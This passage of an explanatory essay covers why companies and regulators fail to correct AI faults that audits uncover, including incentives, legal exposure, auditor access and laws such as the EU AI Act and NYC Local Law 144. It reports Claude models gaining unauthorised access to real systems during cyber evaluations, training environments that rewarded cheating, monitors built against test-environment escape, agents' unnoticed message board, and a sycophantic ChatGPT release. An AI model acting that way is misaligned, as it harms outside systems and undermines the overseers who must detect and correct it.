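Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues describe listed many obstacles. One said that companies won't build monitoring until customers want it enough to pay for it. Others complained that AI companies have few incentives to worry about harm to people, and that developers like to "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly argue that companies that only claim to care about safety may beat their competitors in the short term.

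Participants also worried about companies checking the wrong things. They mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get, and Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

Participants repeatedly raised cost. Monitoring has to become cheaper or companies have to accept paying more, and human reviewers add to the cost. Participants also found it hard to hire experts and train existing staff. One warned that a company without enough AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

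More oversight can make this worse. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were supposed to be exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. A company that responds to every bad audit by adding another approval step may slow down the people looking for the next fault.

These are practitioners' opinions, and if you ask specialists in almost any field what holds them back, many will say money and staff.

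### Owners and engineering time

A finding needs an owner who can pay for the correction. If the owner has to ask another department for money, that department can postpone the correction. Jönsson and colleagues give business owners, domain experts and legal officers defined responsibilities for running an AI application, alongside the engineers. Including business owners makes sense because they often control the budget.

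But a budget doesn't help if the owner would rather spend it on something else. A product manager whose bonus depends on launches may fund new features and leave the repair until next quarter. Or the owner may have the money but no authority over the people who can do the work, such as the team that maintains the customer database.

Reserving engineering time keeps repairs from competing with new features every week, but the amount has to match the number of findings. Suppose the invented company's audits produce 20 findings a month and each takes three engineer-days to correct, for a total of 60 days. If ten engineers each work 20 days a month and reserve 20% of their time, they have 40 days, enough to correct about 13 findings. The backlog would grow by about 80 findings a year. Reserving 30% would cover an average month but leave no spare time for months with more work.

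Engineers can fill reserved time with easy repairs. The company could require them to start with the most severe open finding, but they would then need a way to handle a repair that takes months.

### How Anthropic moved its engineers

A company sometimes has to move far more people than any routine reserve would allow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company decided in early April 2026 that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features.

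Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This was probably better than a fixed end date, which would have let managers reclaim their engineers even if the work was unfinished.

Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it uses to train models. It had been producing these tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. During the roughly month-long freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs.

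The freeze didn't fix everything. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. This happened even though the reviewers had a mandate to find faults and the support of a company-wide effort.

The April effort also left a serious gap. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it had usually checked only a sample of their transcripts afterwards.

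After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier that can block an attempt to escape a test environment before it runs, end the task and alert a person. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

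Anthropic stopped valuable work, which many companies only promise to do. But it moved the most staff before the July incidents, so that move wasn't a response to them. The move also protected things Anthropic already had strong reasons to protect, such as its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The July incidents mainly threatened other organisations, so the pauses that followed are better evidence of how the company responds when outsiders bear the harm. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which doesn't say what the pauses cost.

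### Auditors who are independent and well informed

Preparing for an outside investigation led Anthropic to find another incident. The company had found its first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or worse severity.

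Independence matters because people who built a system have reasons to think it works, and their colleagues may be reluctant to contradict them. But an auditor who doesn't understand the system can miss a fault, or recommend a repair that breaks something else. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams can usually examine the training data and the model's internals, trusted third parties can see part of this, and outside researchers often see only the model's inputs and outputs. Users see even less of how the system works, but they may notice failures that never appear in a controlled test.

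*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), was an early attempt to set out a process for internal audits. Auditors set the scope and the principles to test against, map how the system works and whom it affects, and collect the documents that its developers should have kept. They then test the system. In the last stage, called reflection, they compare the results with the original expectations and write a plan for reducing the risks. The paper acknowledges that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. It illustrates the process with hypothetical examples, so it doesn't show whether companies would carry out the plans.

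Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Evaluators still need the company to grant them access, though, and Reuters reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

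The first results suggest that closer access can lead to more redactions in the published report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. Under the new arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other AI developers.

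The later review may still be more useful, despite its redactions. A review may have no redactions because the reviewers never saw anything worth hiding. Redactions are also less of an obstacle to correcting a fault inside Anthropic, where leaders can read the full evidence, than to outsiders judging how well those leaders responded.

### Leaders and the staff who report problems

People often soften bad news as they pass it up an organisation, even when nobody lies. A reviewer writes that the agent is exposing customers' addresses, a manager reports "some privacy issues in lookup", and the chief executive reads that privacy work is on track. Leaders at OpenAI, for instance, hadn't learned about the agents' message board by early July, more than a month after one of their teams saw it.

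Leaders would stop reading if the invented company sent them everything. It could instead send only its severe confirmed findings, in the reviewer's own words, along with any written disagreement from the product team.

Even a clear warning doesn't guarantee action. By one account, managers heard that an update made ChatGPT too sycophantic and released it anyway. If leaders must write down why they are overruling a finding, they may think harder about it, and an auditor can later check whether their reasons were sound.

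Staff who report problems often take a personal risk for the benefit of strangers. An engineer who delays a launch by reporting a problem annoys her colleagues, and the customers she protects will never know she did it. If her colleagues see her career suffer, they will learn not to report problems, and the company will lose a source of findings that no detector replaces.

METR proposed in October that AI developers let evaluators interview staff in private, according to Reuters. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents already lets employees share confidential information, but a resentful manager could still retaliate against those who do. Anonymity may not protect them if only a few people knew about the fault. Protecting people who report faults can also encourage weak or spiteful complaints, so somebody still has to confirm each report before the company acts on it.

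### Why a company might prefer not to know

A written finding can become evidence in a lawsuit. If the invented company learns about the disclosures and does nothing, its own report may later prove that it knew. Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure as one reason for companies to share less, and workshop participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Fear of legal exposure can also discourage a company from looking for problems at all.

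Suppose a serious fault has a 20% chance of becoming public. It would cost the company $2 million if it hadn't known about the fault and $10 million if it had known and done nothing. Correcting the fault costs $200,000. Leaving aside the price of the audit and the harm to customers, its expected costs are:

| What the company does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 0.2 × $2 million = $400,000 |
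| Looks and corrects the fault | $200,000 |
| Looks and does nothing | 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million |

Looking is the cheapest choice if the company reliably corrects what it finds. But if it corrects only a share *s* of its findings, looking costs less than not looking only when:

200,000*s* + 2,000,000(1 − *s*) < 400,000, or *s* > 89%

A company that corrects half of the faults its audits find would save money by auditing less. Lawyers who discourage an audit may therefore be giving the company sensible financial advice, even though the advice is bad for customers. The remedy inside the company is to get better at correcting faults, which makes it safer to look for them.

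Companies often have lawyers run the investigation, because legal privilege may then keep the results out of court. This can make a company more willing to investigate. But the lawyers may also restrict who reads the results, and could exclude the engineers who need to repair the system. Privilege can also limit what auditors see. METR's access at Anthropic, for example, excludes legally privileged information.

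Ignorance isn't a dependable defence either. Knight Capital's staff didn't act on the warning emails, but the regulator still faulted the firm's procedures. After the July disclosures, Casar (2026), a US congressman, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluations and who was responsible for reviewing them. He also complained that the company hadn't released its transcripts or fully explained when staff must escalate an incident to leaders. By his reading of Anthropic's reply, the earliest of the first three incidents went undetected for about three months, and the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

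Questions like these raise the cost of not looking for faults. In the invented example, tripling the chance of exposure to 60% has little effect on the decision, because it also raises the expected cost of a fault that the company knows about and neglects. The company would still have to correct 83% of its findings for looking to be worthwhile, down from 89%. If the chance of exposure stayed at 20% but the cost of an unknown fault rose from $2 million to $5 million, that share would fall to 56%. Penalties for failing to look could therefore encourage audits more than publicity alone.

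## When the law or the public forces a correction

A company that corrects only half of what its audits find may save money by auditing less. A law can change that incentive, but many laws require nothing beyond an audit or a published report. A law can impose five duties: to record what a system does, to audit it, to report problems, to correct them, and to prove that the correction worked. The invented company could fulfil the first three by logging its 100 monthly disclosures, hiring an auditor to confirm them and publishing the auditor's report, while its agent continued to give out neighbours' addresses.

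### Who has to do what

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New York City's Local Law 144 | California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | No | A written safety framework, but no logs |
| Audit | An assessment before release, which most providers of stand-alone systems do themselves | Yearly, by an independent auditor | No |
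| Report | Serious incidents | A public summary of the audit | Serious safety incidents |
| Correct | Yes | No | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
| Prove the correction | Not directly | No | No |
| Who checks | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | A city department | State officials |
| Deadline | Correct "immediately"; report within 2 to 15 days | An audit within the year before use | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) |
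| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1,500 per violation per day | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeats |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028 | July 2023 | January 2026 (California), January 2027 (New York) |

None of these laws expressly makes a company repeat the test that found the fault.

### From monitoring to recall in the EU

The AI Act comes closest to requiring that a fault be followed until it is corrected. It classifies hiring software as high-risk, so its high-risk rules would cover, for example, a provider that sells a CV-screening tool to 300 employers.

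The provider's first duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, is to actively collect, document and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool exists, following a written plan. The AI Act defines monitoring more narrowly than NIST does. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, monitoring is meant to identify "any need to immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions".

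Suppose the data shows that the tool rejects people who took parental leave nearly twice as often as equally qualified applicants who did not. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the employers that use the tool. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

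The words "reason to consider" make it harder for a provider to plead ignorance, because an unread warning in its own files could arguably be such a reason. A provider that avoids looking for problems also breaches the duty to monitor. But the duty to correct depends on a breach of the Act, so nobody is obliged to act on an audit finding that falls outside the Act's requirements. The meaning of "immediately" is also open to dispute if the only real correction is six weeks of retraining.

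The parental-leave fault may also be a serious incident, since these include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Post-Market Monitoring* gives the deadlines for reporting one under Article 73: normally 15 days, 10 if someone has died, and two for widespread or severe incidents. Authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. An authority should therefore normally act within about three weeks of the provider learning of the incident. If an employer can't reach the provider within 24 hours, the provider's reporting obligations pass to the employer.

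Under Article 79, if the authorities find that a risky system breaks the rules, they must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authorities can ban or restrict the system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the Commission's AI Office similar powers over some systems, including those built into very large online platforms. Its officials can enter premises, copy records and bring in outside auditors. If the office orders a correction, the company must complete it and then describe what it did. The company can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, that is up to €500,000 a day.

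The company's description doesn't prove that the fault is gone, but the AI Office can inspect the system and fine the company for giving misleading information.

From December 2026, the same amendment bans companies from selling a system that foreseeably generates realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct "observed or reported misuse". A provider that ignores such reports may therefore be selling an illegal product.

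### Later dates and a reason not to repair

Most of this chain isn't operating yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* page says the duty to correct starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment delayed the date for stand-alone systems by 16 months.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page still gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. This probably has little effect for now, because the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the main rules for those systems don't apply yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. If it uses all that time, providers of hiring tools will have three months to adapt their plans.

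Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market. For most of them, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant design change. That is reasonable for a product that nobody is still developing, but it could discourage corrections. A provider with an older hiring tool might add a small filter instead of repairing the tool thoroughly, because the repair could bring the whole tool under the Act.

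### New York's audits without a duty to correct

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 100 of 400 men and 60 of 400 women, the rates are 25% and 15%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 15/25, or 0.6. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But under Local Law 144, the employer can publish the ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and gives no guidance on fixing the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

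Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. The law applies if they rely solely on a tool's output, give that output more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule people's conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software, and only one will need an audit because it gives the software's scores more weight than any other factor.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. A missing report doesn't necessarily mean that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true. To their knowledge, nobody had yet complained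 to the department that enforces the law, which isn't surprising if applicants can't tell when an employer has broken it.

Published audits are also hard to compare over time. The city keeps no public collection, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits*. They noticed that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the previous year's result. Yearly audits could show whether a tool has improved only if someone keeps the earlier figures.

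In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The state auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

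The department had a workbook for these reviews but didn't use it or consult the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

A promise like that needs a follow-up. The Comptroller has followed up on a related subject, the city's own use of AI, and found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) adds another reporting duty by requiring a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

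### Can publication be enough?

Defenders of Local Law 144 can argue that it was meant to encourage corrections, not order them. Applicants were expected to avoid unfair tools, so employers and software companies would want better audit results. A software company might also repair a tool before its first audit, and the public would never see the bad result.

The published figures fit this account. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in an earlier collection of 13 reports were above 0.8. But the figures would look the same if employers with bad results had kept them private. The headline of Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests that some employers may also have avoided the problem by using less AI.

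Even an honest audit can produce too favorable a ratio if applicants' details are missing. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. It also selects 10 of another 100 applicants who didn't state their sex. In the extreme case where all 100 were women, the tool selected 55 of 200 women, or 27.5%, and the true ratio is 0.55. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

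Publication seemed to work in Gender Shades, where three companies improved their software after researchers named them. The researchers chose the test, ran it on every product and published the results. Under New York City's Local Law 144, each employer decides whether the law applies, where to post the result and when to replace it. Publication is much more likely to put pressure on a company that can't control what the public sees. The city could start cheaply by keeping every audit permanently on a website.

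### State laws and a White House promise

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the law doesn't require them to use an auditor.

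SB 53 indirectly requires developers to correct problems, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to fix every severe problem an outside evaluator finds, ignoring the evaluator becomes a violation. The drawback is that a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

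Illinois, by contrast, amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and to require employers to give notice that they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An Illinois employer whose audit reveals unlawful discrimination has to change what it does, even though the audit has no special legal force. Prohibiting the discrimination avoids the gap in Local Law 144, but someone still has to detect it, and rejected applicants rarely see how the tool scored everyone else.

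The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors at six large technology companies. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would be breaking its commitment but not the law.

### When outside pressure works

The law or the public can force a correction only if outsiders can detect the fault. If software misjudges three faces in ten, testing it on a few dozen photographs is enough to show the problem. But ordinary test questions would almost never expose the hypothetical agent's disclosures, so an auditor needs the company's logs to find faults that rare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules for Local Law 144 don't specify how auditors get access to an algorithm or what evidence they should collect.

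Sometimes even the company that sells the system can't get the evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* examines hiring software built on another company's model. The seller is responsible for complying with the AI Act but may lack the technical information to prove that it does. The 2026 amendment requires suppliers and sellers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. It is not yet clear whether a small software company can negotiate much information or access from a large model developer.

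Pressure also has to reach someone who can fix the tool. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors. An employer can complain to the vendor or cancel its contract, but it can't retrain the model. If 300 employers use the same faulty tool, 300 audits may describe the same fault without naming the vendor that could fix it for all of them.

When others can repeat a test, it is harder for a company to declare a fault fixed on its own authority. The US road-safety regulator asked Waymo for its tests and criteria, which would help the agency check the school-bus fix for itself.

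Finally, leaving the fault in place has to cost the company more than repairing it. If a repair costs $200,000, a company paying $1,500 a day for one violation could wait 133 days before the fines exceeded the price of the repair. A regulator that can stop the product can make delay more expensive immediately. But shutting down a useful service also hurts its users, so regulators may hesitate. They can more easily issue a narrower order, such as California's decision to bar Waymo's cars from freeways but not other roads.

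Naming the company and having a repeatable test may be enough to get a frequent, visible fault corrected, since Gender Shades had little more than that. Correcting rare faults probably also requires access to logs and a regulator with real power. These conclusions rest on a handful of well-known cases, and nobody has counted how often similar pressure failed without attracting attention.

### Paperwork and candour

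One objection to reporting duties is that they produce documents instead of repairs. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how this happened at US federal agencies. Each new procedure made particular decisions easier to review, but together the procedures caused delay, cost and "defensive documentation". Changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, with 700,000 comments to process and a 200-page preamble to write.

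People may also soften what they write if they expect a regulator to read it, just as they soften bad news for their managers. A vague note is safer in court but much less useful to whoever has to fix the problem.

Caputo proposes rewarding good audits instead of only demanding records. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards, and an agency could reuse one evaluation across many decisions. Nobody has tried this, and it is meant for government agencies, but the principle could apply to companies too.

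Regulators can also ask for less information in the first report, which gives engineers less reason to delay it until it sounds right. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, the first report can have gaps as long as the developer discloses them. The detail required depends on the severity of the incident.

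Publishing an unfavorable audit can cost an employer more than hiding it. Suppose an audit shows an impact ratio of 0.6, and publishing it would raise the chance of a $5 million discrimination claim from 2% to 15%. Publishing then adds $650,000 in expected costs. Hiding the audit for a year risks at most $547,500 in fines for a single violation, and if the city catches one violation in 17, the expected fine is about $32,000.

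Larger fines and better enforcement would narrow this gap. So would some legal protection for employers who publish a bad result and correct the tool. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered this. The protection should probably cover only regulators' penalties, because it would be unfair to take away the right to compensation from applicants the tool had already rejected. It should also depend on an outside auditor repeating the original test and finding that the ratio has improved. Otherwise an employer could earn the protection by announcing a correction that didn't work.
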